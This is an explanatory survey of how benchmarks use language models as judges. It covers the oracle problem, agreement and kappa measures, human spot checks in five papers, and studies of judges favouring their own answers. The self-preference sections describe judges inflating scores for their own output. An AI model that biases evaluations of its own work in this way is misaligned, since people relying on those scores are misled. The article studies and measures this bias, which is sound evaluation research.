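# How benchmarks check a language model that judges its own answers, and what error remains

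## What is a model-based oracle, and why do benchmarks use one?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A short program can apply the rule when the answers are letters or numbers, but when they are sentences or paragraphs, benchmarks often use a language model, which reads each answer and returns a verdict, usually "correct" or "incorrect". In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, so a language model that marks benchmark answers is a model-based oracle. It is more commonly called an "LLM-as-a-judge", or just a judge.

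Sometimes the judge is the same model that wrote the answer, which is called self-judging. Researchers who rely on a judge usually defend it with a spot check, in which people re-mark a sample of the answers and compare their marks with the judge's. Undetected mistakes remain in the published score as residual oracle error.

### The oracle problem

A software test runs a program on an input and checks whether the result is correct. Whatever decides this is called a "test oracle", a term that goes back to a 1978 work by William Howden. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines a test oracle as a predicate that takes a record of the program's inputs and outputs and returns true or false. For a program that squares its input, the oracle only has to check that the output equals the input times itself.

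Few programs can be checked so simply. Often nobody has written down in full what the program should do, so a person has to look at each output, which limits how much anyone can test. The oracle problem is that many systems have no practical, mechanical test for whether an output is right.

Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, applies the idea to research on language models and reports what happened in one project that neglected it. The project asked judges to pick the faithful answer out of two, where a model had written the unfaithful one. A setting that limited the judges' output to five tokens (word fragments) also applied, by mistake, to one of the models that wrote the unfaithful answers, and it cut those answers to a few words. One judge's accuracy was about 0.64 on the Turkish items, against 0.96 on an English set. The gap remained when the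 sample grew from 50 items to 500. Only reading the raw text exposed the fault, and the gap disappeared once Ballı corrected the setting.

For comparison, Ballı then set out to make fifty false sentences by replacing a number in a true one, but deliberately left twenty unchanged. Comparing each sentence with its original caught all twenty. This evidence comes from one author's preprint about one pipeline, and it concerns faulty test items rather than a judge's verdicts. The contrast still matters for marking, because a program can check whether a number has changed but not whether a fluent paragraph is false.

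### Why open-ended answers put benchmarks in this position

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes marking a response as deciding whether it belongs to the question's set of correct answers. If the set has only one member, comparing strings is enough. In mathematics the set may be infinite, since a quantity can be written in endlessly many equivalent ways, but software can often test whether two expressions are equivalent. In ordinary language, the same point can be paraphrased in too many ways to list.

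Multiple choice allows only one correct answer per question, which explains much of its popularity. It also changes the task from producing an answer to telling a right option from wrong ones. To measure how much this can matter, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, so guessing gives 10%. It scored 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA. A high multiple-choice score is therefore weak evidence that a model could have produced the answer without seeing the options.

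The other option is to have people mark every response. In the same study, human markers spent more than a minute per response on average, even with the correct answer, web search and calculators available. *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether models keep to norms of research integrity, has 21,600 responses. At a minute each, one person would need 360 hours to mark them all once. *SciIntBench* used two language models to label the whole set and had people label 1,000 responses.

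How common such judges are depends on what one counts. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers of 2018 to 2024. Free response was the most common answer format, present in 46.4% of the benchmarks, but 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. Only 17.1% used a language model as judge, and 13.0% used human ratings. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,334 papers on text generation. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of these papers used a model as judge. In 2025, 46% did, and 43% used human evaluation. The 17.1% and 46% do not show a trend, because the second study counts papers rather than benchmarks and leaves out tasks whose outputs a program can verify, where exact matching is mostly used.

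### One marking step

A benchmark might ask a model "Which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Venus?" and get the reply "Almost all of it is CO2." If the reference answer (the answer prepared in advance) is "carbon dioxide", a string comparison would mark the reply wrong even though it is correct.

A program puts the question, the reply and the reference answer (if there is one) into a marking prompt, which contains fixed instructions that define what counts as correct and how the judge should format its verdict. The judge's output is text, so the program then has to extract a mark from it, typically 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

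Each part involves a decision that can change the mark. Suppose another model replies "carbon dioxide, with about a third nitrogen". The main claim is right, but the addition is wrong because nitrogen makes up only a few per cent. Whether the reply passes depends on the marking prompt's rule for false additions or, if there is none, on the judge. The extraction can also fail. In *SciIntBench* one judge, GPT-5.5, returned a usable verdict for 99.5% of the responses, and the other, Claude Opus 4.7, for 95.5%, leaving 979 without a mark from it. Somebody has to decide whether to count such cases as wrong, exclude them or send them back to the judge.

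After the last item the program averages the marks. With n answers and a mark ẑᵢ of 1 or 0 for each, the published score is

p̂ = (ẑ₁ + ẑ₂ + … + ẑₙ) / n.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this is the share of answers the judge marked correct, which generally differs from the share that are actually correct.

### What a verdict rests on

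The term "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how a verdict is reached but gives no reason to trust it. This distinction is the basis of *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies in which language models write oracles for ordinary software or act as oracles themselves. Mughal and Bilal ask what form an oracle takes, what mechanism it uses to decide pass or fail, and what its source of authority is, meaning what someone could cite to defend the verdict.

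They distinguish seven such sources: a description of what the program should do, the existing code and its tests, a separate implementation, an earlier version of the program, criteria that a person supplies, plain signs of failure such as a crash, and the model's own knowledge. Of the 83 studies, 22 use the mechanism of asking a model for the verdict, but they draw on very different sources. Nine rely only on what the model learned in training. Eight rely on a written description, three on criteria from a person, one on the code, and one on an earlier version of the program.

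The review excludes tests of language models themselves, so its scheme applies to benchmarks only by analogy. A benchmark's judge may use a reference answer, a written rubric (a list of what a good answer must contain), or neither.

- **A reference answer** does not appear among the seven sources. It is an expected output, and it carries the authority of whoever prepared it, be that a specialist, a textbook or another model.
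- **A rubric** counts as a specification in Mughal and Bilal's terms if it is a lasting document that others can inspect, and as criteria from a person if somebody wrote it for one run only.
- **With neither**, the judge has only its training to go on. Mughal and Bilal warn that such an oracle "can be wrong with no signal that it is".

A judge with a reference answer decides whether two texts mean the same thing in the context of the question, while a judge without one has to decide whether the answer is true. Chandak and colleagues expect the comparison to be easier usually, but they give an exception. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, checking the answer for a cycle is simple, while deciding whether it has the same structure as a reference graph is a notoriously hard computation.

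They name Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, two benchmarks of difficult questions, as examples that already use references this way. But the method needs questions with one correct answer. When Chandak and colleagues converted two multiple-choice benchmarks to free response, they dropped more than half of the questions, many because the wording made sense only with the options in view. Summaries and translations have no single right version, so a rubric suits them better.

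Mughal and Bilal call their ordering of sources a conceptual claim about how well one can defend a verdict, so it is not a measured ranking of reliability. They add that a defective specification may deserve less trust than a well-tested program. A benchmark judge that follows a mistaken reference answer will repeat the mistake on every answer it marks.

### When the judge wrote the answer

Judges also differ in how they relate to the model under test. In self-judging, the same model writes and marks the answers, though the marking prompt can be a new request with no sign of who wrote the answer. Same-family judging is a weaker case, in which the judge is a different model from the same line of development, as when GPT-5.4-mini marks answers by GPT-5.4. An unrelated judge comes from another developer. Ballı's project used both self-judging and unrelated judges. DeepSeek judged pairs of its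 own answers, and Gemini and GLM, which come from other companies, also judged pairs of DeepSeek's answers.

Models with unrelated origins can still have correlated errors, meaning they get the same items wrong more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. This can happen when two companies train their models on much the same text.

The effect of self-judging on a leaderboard also depends on which model judges which answers. If one fixed model judges every contestant, including itself, only its own score involves self-judging, and any leniency towards itself raises that score relative to the others. If each model judges its own answers, self-judging affects every score, possibly to different degrees.

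The same model can also help create the benchmark. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 31.2% contained tasks generated by language models, and a model that writes a question may well supply the reference answer too. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how web pages get into AI-written search answers, rates the risk of circularity highest when one model produces the rewritten page, the response and the score. It recommends using generators and judges from different families. Mughal and Bilal make a similar point about software, ranking an independently developed program above a consensus among programs that one model wrote. By the same reasoning, a reference answer from the model under test gives its judge little independent information, even if it looks like any other reference.

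### Four measures and one example

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 answers from one model, and 950 of them are correct. The judge accepts all the correct answers, but also 20 of the 50 wrong ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly right | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Truly wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

The benchmark reports an accuracy of 97%, and the true figure is 95%.

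*Sensitivity* is the share of truly correct answers that the judge accepts, here 950 out of 950, or 100%. *Specificity* is the share of truly wrong answers that it rejects, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. The other 40% of the wrong answers are false acceptances. Lee and colleagues use human marks as the truth in both definitions, assuming that people either agree or have a fixed way to settle their differences.

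In the older vocabulary of Barr and colleagues, an oracle is complete if it accepts everything that is right and sound if everything it accepts is right. They measure both properties against the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right and is available only in trivial cases. The judge in the example is complete but not sound.

*Agreement* is the share of answers on which the judge's mark matches the true one or, in practice, a human's. Here it is (950 + 30) / 1,000, or 98%. The figure is high mainly because few answers are wrong. A judge that accepted every answer unread would reach 95% agreement, even though its specificity would be zero.

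*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that one would expect by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, a test of 21 judges, give the usual formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected if the two sets of marks had nothing to do with each other but kept their totals. In the example, both would say "right" in 0.95 × 0.97 = 92.15% of cases and both would say "wrong" in 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15%, so pₑ is 0.923. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.74. The judge that accepts everything gets a kappa of exactly zero.

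Higher agreement doesn't always mean a higher kappa. In *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 as a judge agreed with the majority of three human markers on 90.8% of 997 cases, well below the 98% in the example, but its kappa was higher, at 0.857. From these two numbers, chance agreement works out at about 36%, against 92% in the example. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two answers, Norman and colleagues found agreement of about 85% but a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between those two figures, because their agreement figure also leaves out the pairs that the human markers called a tie.

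Both measures also change with the mix of right and wrong answers, even when the judge stays the same. If the judge in the example graded 500 right and 500 wrong answers with the same sensitivity (100%) and specificity (60%), agreement would fall to 80% and kappa to 0.60. An agreement figure from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the same judge's agreement on another, or even on the same benchmark with a weaker model.

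Researchers in at least one field, healthcare, nonetheless report kappa more often than any other measure of agreement. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found it in 13 of 49 studies. But readers can't tell from a kappa of 0.74 that the judge accepts two in five wrong answers. Specificity measures this directly, but it is harder to estimate because only truly wrong answers count towards it. A random sample of 100 from the 1,000 would contain about five wrong answers, and the judge would have accepted two of them on average.

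## How do benchmark authors check their judges today?

Spot checks differ widely across five papers from 2025 and 2026. Where the papers give a sample size, it ranges from 80 to 1,000 verdicts. Some checks were done by an outside expert and others by one of the paper's own authors. Agreement with the judge ranges from 80% to 100%, partly because of which verdicts people checked rather than how good the judge was.

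### Who judges whom

The clearest case of self-judging is *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on Korean fire-safety law. It collected 876 questions from a government petition portal and used the National Fire Agency's official replies as reference answers. Five models answered the questions, and GPT-4o marked each answer 1 or 0, with instructions to accept answers that were factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer" (the official reply). GPT-4o was also one of the five models tested, and it scored highest in all three test conditions. The other four models came from other developers.

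*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) studies how well confidence measures reflect different kinds of uncertainty, using a judge from the same family as one of the models it marks. The study used 539 questions with one correct answer, 539 with several, and 539 too ambiguous to answer without asking for more detail. GPT-5 rewrote the questions into these three forms, and people then reviewed all of them and edited many. GPT-5 also marked the answers of five models, including GPT-4.1. It compared answers to the first two types of question with a reference, and for the ambiguous questions it only decided whether the model had asked for clarification or committed itself to an answer.

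In Wang and Mahjoubfar's *AMIGO* (2026), language models do several jobs. The benchmark is a guessing game in which a model sees a gallery of similar dresses and has to find a hidden target by asking at most 20 yes-or-no questions. A program can check the final guess by comparing two image numbers, but three other steps depend on a model:

- **The oracle** looks at the hidden dress and answers the questions with yes, no or unsure. It runs on Qwen3-VL, which is also one of the five models under test.
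- **The rule checker**, which uses GLM-5.2, rejects forbidden questions, such as those about colour or sleeve length.
- **The verification step** decides whether the questions and answers justified a correct guess. It asks the tested model itself the same questions about each candidate dress and eliminates dresses whose answers clearly conflict with the oracle's. A correct guess counts as verified only if the hidden dress finishes as the single best match.

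The oracle supplies evidence rather than marking answers, so it isn't strictly a judge, but its mistakes still affect the score. The verification step is closer to self-judging, and it produces the benchmark's main measure. Wang and Mahjoubfar warn that a pass should not count as "model-independent proof of visual correctness".

The other two papers used judges unrelated to the models they judged. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) studied prompts that seem safe after five attempts but produce a harmful response if tried often enough. GPT-4o-mini labelled the responses of two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, to 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark.

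*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge to check the benchmark itself. Its system, BenchMaker, has GPT-4o mini write multiple-choice questions and their answer key. Qwen-Plus then rates whether each question is well defined and its key is correct. Yuan and colleagues chose a judge from another developer to avoid self-preference. A program can mark the tested models' answers, so the judge is needed only to check the questions. If it makes a mistake, it may miss a faulty question or rate a sound one poorly.

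The label "LLM-as-a-judge" can also refer to a step in which a model revises an answer instead of marking it. *Large Language Model enabled Mathematical Modeling* (Zhang, 2025), an undergraduate dissertation, uses it for a step in which DeepSeek-R1 reviews and criticises its own solution to an optimisation problem, then writes a new one. With this step, accuracy on the NL4OPT benchmark rose from 78.8% to 92.3%. GPT-4 helped produce the reference solutions by turning structured descriptions of the NL4OPT problems into code. The results served as the ground truth, after about 15% of the problems were dropped because the conversion failed or the problem had no solution.

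### How many verdicts people checked, and which ones

The table lists the human checks in the five papers. AMIGO has two rows because people checked its oracle and its rule checker separately.

| Paper | What the model judged | Who checked, and how many | How they chose the sample | Did checkers see the model's verdicts? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues | GPT-4o: its own answers | Two authors, number not given | Not described | Not stated | 88.3% |
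| Goloburda and colleagues | GPT-5: answers of five models | One annotator, 50 per model and question type | "Sampled", method not given | Not stated | 98.0%, 99.3% and 100% by question type |
| Wang and Mahjoubfar, oracle | Qwen3-VL: questions about the hidden dress | One fashion expert, 500 | Random, 100 per tested model | Not stated, but the expert answered from the image | 95.2% |
| Wang and Mahjoubfar, rule checker | GLM-5.2: whether questions broke the rules | Human annotators, 1,000 | 200 per tested model | Not stated | 94.0% |
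| Broadwater and Broadwater | GPT-4o-mini: responses of two models | One author, 200 | 100 per model, method not described | No | 80.0% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen-Plus: generated questions and keys | Several authors, 80 | Random | Not stated | 93.8%, calculated from their counts |

People checked only a small share of the answers in these studies. Goloburda and colleagues had 8,085 answers to mark, and the human marker in the AIRBench experiments read 200 of the two models' roughly 1.8 million responses. A small share is not a serious problem in itself, because the precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many verdicts people check and how they choose them. However, several of the papers do not make clear how the checked verdicts were chosen.

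Even the number of verdicts checked can be uncertain. Fifty answers from each of five models would make 250 per question type, but no whole number of agreements out of 250 gives the reported 99.3%. Since 149 out of 150 does, the annotator may have checked only three models. The paper also mentions "all three models" in two other places. If so, the annotator checked 450 verdicts in total and disagreed with four.

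The 100% agreement on ambiguous questions rests on very one-sided data. By the judge's count, the five models asked for clarification in only 23 of 2,695 cases, and three of them never did. A sample of 150 or 250 responses would contain about one or two such requests on average. A judge that labelled every response as an answer, without reading any, would have reached about 99% agreement. The result is therefore very weak evidence that GPT-5 recognises requests for clarification. A later section discusses what a sample without any disagreement can prove in general.

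The AIRBench sample, by contrast, has a far higher share of judged failures than the full runs. The published label counts show that GPT-4o-mini judged 90 of the 200 sampled responses to be failures. In the full runs it did so for only 7.5% of Qwen's responses and 0.63% of Gemma's, so 100 random responses from each model would have contained about eight judged failures in total. Oversampling failures is a sensible way to learn about rare cases, but it means the 80.0% agreement can't be used as an estimate of agreement across the benchmark.

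The meaning of the disagreements also depends on how Broadwater and Broadwater chose the 200 responses. The judge passed 110 of them, and the human marker called 23 of those (21%) failures. If the same share of passed responses were failures throughout the runs, more than a fifth of all responses would be failures, far above the published rates. If the sample instead contained unusually many borderline responses, the 21% can't be applied to the rest of the runs. Broadwater and Broadwater say only that the responses came from the experiments, so a reader can't tell whether the sample was representative.

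### Who the human markers were

In three of the five papers, the authors marked the sample themselves. This is convenient because they know the task, but they also have an interest in a judge that works. Hiding the judge's verdict limits that interest's influence on the marks, and only Broadwater and Broadwater say they did this. AMIGO's fashion expert answered each question by looking at the dress, which at least required an independent answer.

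Of the five, only Chae and colleagues report how well people agreed with each other. Their two raters worked independently and reached a kappa of 0.88. Both had the official reply and the relevant legal documents, which Chae and colleagues argue made legal expertise unnecessary. This also means that the raters and the judge relied on the same reference answer. *SciIntBench*, described in the previous section, went further by comparing its judge with the majority of three human markers.

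Training the human marker may also raise agreement with the judge. Broadwater and Broadwater ran an earlier check in which the judge and the human agreed on 74.1% of responses, with a kappa of 0.484. They then trained the human on the AIRBench rubric and ran the second check, in which agreement was 80.0% and kappa was 0.598. The paper does not isolate the effect of the training.

The same study shows that agreement depends heavily on the number of categories. On AIRBench's three-level scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, the judge and the human gave the same score in only 49.0% of cases. The main source of disagreement was a label for responses that failed to refuse properly. The comparison counted this label as 0.5, but the human marker gave 57 of the 77 responses with this label a 0 and only three a 0.5. Broadwater and Broadwater therefore used only two categories, counting 0 and 0.5 as failures and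 1 as a non-failure.

### Which mistakes the judges made

Chae and colleagues published a complete table of the judge's marks against the human ones, as percentages of the answers they checked:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct | 61.2 | 0.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o: incorrect | 10.8 | 27.1 | 37.9 |
| Total | 72.0 | 28.0 | 100 |

Measured against the human marks, GPT-4o's sensitivity is 61.2 / 72.0, or 85%, and its specificity is 27.1 / 28.0, or about 97%. GPT-4o was stricter than the human raters, accepting 62.1% of its own answers while they accepted 72.0%.

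Kappa is about 0.74. The invented judge in the previous section had almost the same kappa but made the opposite mistake, accepting too many wrong answers, so kappa alone would not distinguish the two judges.

In the individual cases, GPT-4o tended to reject answers that gave more detail than a short official reply, which may explain why it was so strict. The answers it wrongly accepted were generic and left out something specific, such as the Ministry of National Defense. Chae and colleagues suggest varying the prompt or using several judges to reduce the strictness. They also read GPT-4o's best score, 58.97%, as a sign of a persistent gap between models and experts. If the checked answers are typical, part of that gap comes from the judge's strictness.

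AMIGO's rule checker erred in the other direction. Human annotators disagreed with it on 60 of 1,000 questions, and in 51 of these the checker had accepted a question that broke the rules. Wang and Mahjoubfar report a precision of 86.1% and a recall of 97.2% for invalid questions, "under the audit convention used for this table". Recall normally means the share of invalid questions that the checker catches, and precision means the share of its rejections that are justified. The mismatch counts fit the published percentages only if the two terms are swapped. The checker then caught about 316 of 367 invalid questions, or 86%, and 316 of its 325 rejections were justified. It therefore missed 14% of invalid questions, not the 3% that the published recall figure implies under the normal definition. Wang and Mahjoubfar do state the direction of the error correctly, and say that the true rate of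 rule-breaking is probably higher than the one they report.

In BenchMaker, the authors found six faulty items among the 80, three with a wrong answer key and three with no correct option. The judge, Qwen-Plus, caught three of the six and wrongly flagged two other items. It agreed with the authors on 75 of the 80 items (93.8%), one more than if it had flagged nothing.

It also matters whether people check single answers or whole games, because the error rates can differ. AMIGO's expert agreed with the oracle on 95.2% of single questions. If disagreements are independent, about one in four games with six valid questions contains at least one answer that the expert would have given differently. Wang and Mahjoubfar tested how much damage one wrong answer can do. They took games that a model had won with verified evidence, reversed one of the oracle's answers and let the model continue. The strongest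 model, Gemma4-31B, still found the right dress in 59% of these games on average, and Step3-VL-10B in only 30%. Natural errors on borderline questions may do less damage than these deliberate reversals at random points.

### Checking one model with another

Human marking is slow, so some authors also compare the judge's answers with another model's. Wang and Mahjoubfar had Qwen3.5 answer 3,327 questions that the original oracle had already answered, many more than the expert saw. The two models agreed on 90.8%, with a kappa of 0.816. Agreement ranged only from 89.7% to 92.4% depending on which contestant's games the questions came from, which is some evidence that the oracle was not much less reliable for any one contestant.

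However, the second model isn't an independent check, because it comes from the same family as the first and is also one of the models under test. Correlated errors between the two would raise their agreement without making either more accurate. Wang and Mahjoubfar attribute the remaining 9.2% of disagreements mainly to ambiguous questions, pointing out that the expert agreed with the original oracle more often than the second model did. That is consistent with their explanation, but also with the second model making more mistakes. The expert marked a separate sample, and no person judged which model was right when the two disagreed.

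Broadwater and Broadwater compared two marking schemes, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both. It marked responses to a second set of harmful prompts, StrongREJECT, using their own failure labels and that benchmark's official rubric. With a safety instruction in place, the two schemes agreed on 98.8% of responses, but kappa was only 0.387 because failures were rare. Broadwater and Broadwater describe the comparison as "corroborating evidence rather than independent human validation". This caution is justified because a harmful response that GPT-4o-mini fails to recognise could pass under both schemes.

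Yuan and colleagues looked for bias with no new human marks at all. They took MATH, an established set of mathematics problems, and assumed that every item in it was sound. Any pattern in the judge's lower ratings would then be a fault of the judge. They found that the longer Qwen-Plus's written analysis was, the lower its rating for correctness tended to be. Harder problems led to longer analyses, which gave the judge more room for mistakes. They corrected for this with a regression,

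f(i) = βᵢ + β_len × (length of the judge's analysis) + ε,

where f(i) is the average rating of benchmark generator i, ε is the remaining error, and βᵢ is the rating after the correction.

They then scaled the corrected ratings so that the human-written benchmark scored 1. BenchMaker's questions scored 0.930 for mathematics, 1.020 for general knowledge and 1.032 for common sense. A score above 1 means that the judge rated the generated questions higher than the human-written ones. These scores do not measure the share of faulty questions. The only direct evidence of that share is the manual check of 80 items, which put it at 7.5%.

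### What the authors claim, and what they leave out

The strength of the claims made for a judge does not closely match its measured agreement with people. Goloburda and colleagues write that their judge "aligns closely with human judgments". Yuan and colleagues, whose judge also agreed with people on more than nine items in ten, conclude only that a judge can serve as a "partial proxy" for human evaluation. That is fair, because their judge missed half of the faults. Broadwater and Broadwater are the most explicit about the limits. They say their check supports using the judge for the two-way division but "does not establish error-free labels", and they note that the judge's mistakes affect both the data used to predict failures and the data used to confirm them.

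None of the five papers gives a margin of error for its main agreement figure. Broadwater and Broadwater give one for the weaker three-level result, from 42% to 56%. Wang and Mahjoubfar give 95% intervals for the models' scores, but those intervals reflect only the uncertainty from playing a limited number of games and don't account for the oracle's errors. No paper uses its human marks to correct its published scores, even where the checks point to an error in a known direction, as with the fire-safety questions.

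The checks also don't cover all of the judging. Neither of AMIGO's human audits covers the verification step, in which the tested model helps decide whether its own success counts. On the fire-safety benchmark, the raters checked only GPT-4o's answers. Their marks show that GPT-4o was strict with itself, but not whether it was even stricter with the other four models, which one would need to know to detect self-preference.

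## Does a model favour its own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good ones by other models. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers often are better. When GPT-4o gives itself the top score, as it did on the fire-safety questions in the previous section, it may be biased or it may have written the best answers. To tell these apart, researchers need a measure of quality that does not come from the judge. Studies with such a measure find that much of strong models' apparent favouritism reflects better answers. The remaining bias differs widely between models, and some rate their own answers too low.

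### Early findings

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described a model's favouring of its own answers as "self-enhancement bias". According to *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), Zheng's team compared how often each model won under language-model judges and under human judges, and took higher scores for a judge's own answers as a sign of bias. They did not state the statistical assumptions behind this conclusion.

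In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favour their own text because they can recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two datasets. Each model received its own summaries paired with summaries by another model or a person. It picked the better summary in one task and the one it had written in another. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

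The study had no human ratings of quality, but some bias was evident from the scores. If model A gives its own summaries a score of 0.6 against B's, B should give its own 0.4 against A's. For every pair of models, the two scores added up to more than 1, so at least one model in each pair was overrating itself, though this method cannot show which one.

Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to make them better or worse at recognising their own summaries. Self-preference rose and fell roughly linearly with recognition, though they caution that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. In another test, they told the judge who had written each summary, sometimes with the names swapped. On one dataset, the two GPT models preferred whichever summary carried their own name. There was no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

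### Subtracting quality from the score

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use other judges as the measure of quality. They treat a judge's rating of an answer as the answer's true quality plus a bias. The probability that the judge picks its own answer is then σ(δ + b), where δ is the difference in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's bias towards its own, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased "gold" judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score (difference between the biased and the gold judge) is the average gap between the two:

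DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

An unbiased judge scores zero, however good its own answers are. For example, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own answers even though it preferred them to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 52.3% of cases, because they were better in 54.5% of cases according to the gold judgment.

The gold judgment combines the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It agreed with human markers in 74% of cases on a sample of 100 instructions. The stronger of two models had a win rate of 66% under the gold judgment and 63% under the human markers' judgment. A DBG score of two or three percentage points is therefore hard to distinguish from error in the gold judgment. But the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), scored 41.7 points when it judged its own answers against Llama's, while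 the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1.

Style explains part of the bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style. The DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B then fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. In a benchmark, however, the rewriting model can introduce or remove mistakes.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human ratings instead, and estimate the bias with a regression. In simplified form, it is

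judge's score = aⱼ + βⱼ × human score + γⱼ × own + λ × family + ηₔ + ε.

Here "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "family" is 1 if a different model from the same family wrote it. The term aⱼ accounts for how strict or lenient a judge is in general, βⱼ for how closely it follows the human scores, and ηₔ for differences between the qualities rated. The remaining error is ε. Self-preference is γⱼ, the extra score a judge gives its own answer over another model's when people rate the two equally. For example, if βⱼ = 0.8, γⱼ = 0.25 and the other terms are zero, a judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another model's when people rate both at 0.5.

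Nine models answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 answers, one at a time, on six qualities such as completeness and logical correctness. Three trained people also rated every answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated itself. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

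These biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most average scores lay between 0.9 and 1, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also only about 0.02. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bias from the judge's scores, which requires human ratings of similar answers. The estimate also depends on people and judges treating features such as length the same way. If only the judge favours long answers, the regression can overstate self-preference in a judge that writes long answers, or hide it in one that writes short answers.

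### When the right answer is known

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions whose answers a program can check, so it needed no reference judges. The questions were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (from MMLU) and the short Python programming tasks of MBPP+. Eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families each judged their own answers against those of seven other models, from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o.

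The judge saw the question and two unnamed answers, and had to output "A", "B" or a tie without any reasoning. It judged every pair twice, once in each order. If it picked a different answer each time, the result counted as a tie.

The main measures use only questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct:

- **Judge accuracy** is the share of these questions on which the judge picked the correct answer.
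- **Legitimate self-preference** looks at the times the judge picked its own answer, and is the share in which that answer was correct.
- **Harmful self-preference** looks at the questions on which only the other model was right, and is the share in which the judge still picked its own answer.

Models that were better at answering were also better at judging, with a correlation of 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+. Better models also picked their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. For Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge on MATH500, legitimate self-preference was 97.3%. This is the best evidence that much of capable models' self-preference is justified.

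The same model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged badly when its own answer was wrong. Its harmful self-preference was 86% on MATH500, 73% on MMLU and 63% on MBPP+. This is compatible with the earlier result because the model was seldom wrong on a problem that another model had solved. More skilled judges tended to show more harmful self-preference, clearly on MATH500 and MMLU but weakly on MBPP+. Larger models can still have low DBG scores because DBG averages over all answers, while harmful self-preference covers only the judge's mistakes.

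The 86% is an average of seven percentages, one for each compared model: 53% against GPT-4o, 50% against Mistral-Small and 100% against each of the other five. Some of these are based on very few problems. Against Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-72B's judge accuracy was 98.8%, so the 100% is based on at most six misjudged problems out of 500. Pooling all the cases would probably give a figure below 86%, because GPT-4o is more likely than a weak model to be right where Qwen is wrong.

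The published tables also contradict each other. For Qwen2.5-72B against Phi-3.5 on MATH500, they list both legitimate and harmful self-preference as 100%. Harmful self-preference of 100% means the judge picked its own answer whenever only Phi-3.5 was right. Those choices were wrong, so legitimate self-preference must be below 100%. The two tables therefore can't describe the same set of verdicts, and the exact percentages need some caution.

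Harmful self-preference can occur without favouritism. A model that makes a mistake when answering may repeat it when judging, and would then prefer the wrong answer whoever had written it (the next section covers such errors). Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that Roytburg and colleagues (2026) attribute almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer is better. The experiment by Chen, Wei and colleagues can't separate favouritism from repeated mistakes. That would require showing the judge the same mistake in another model's answer.

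### Reasoning before the verdict

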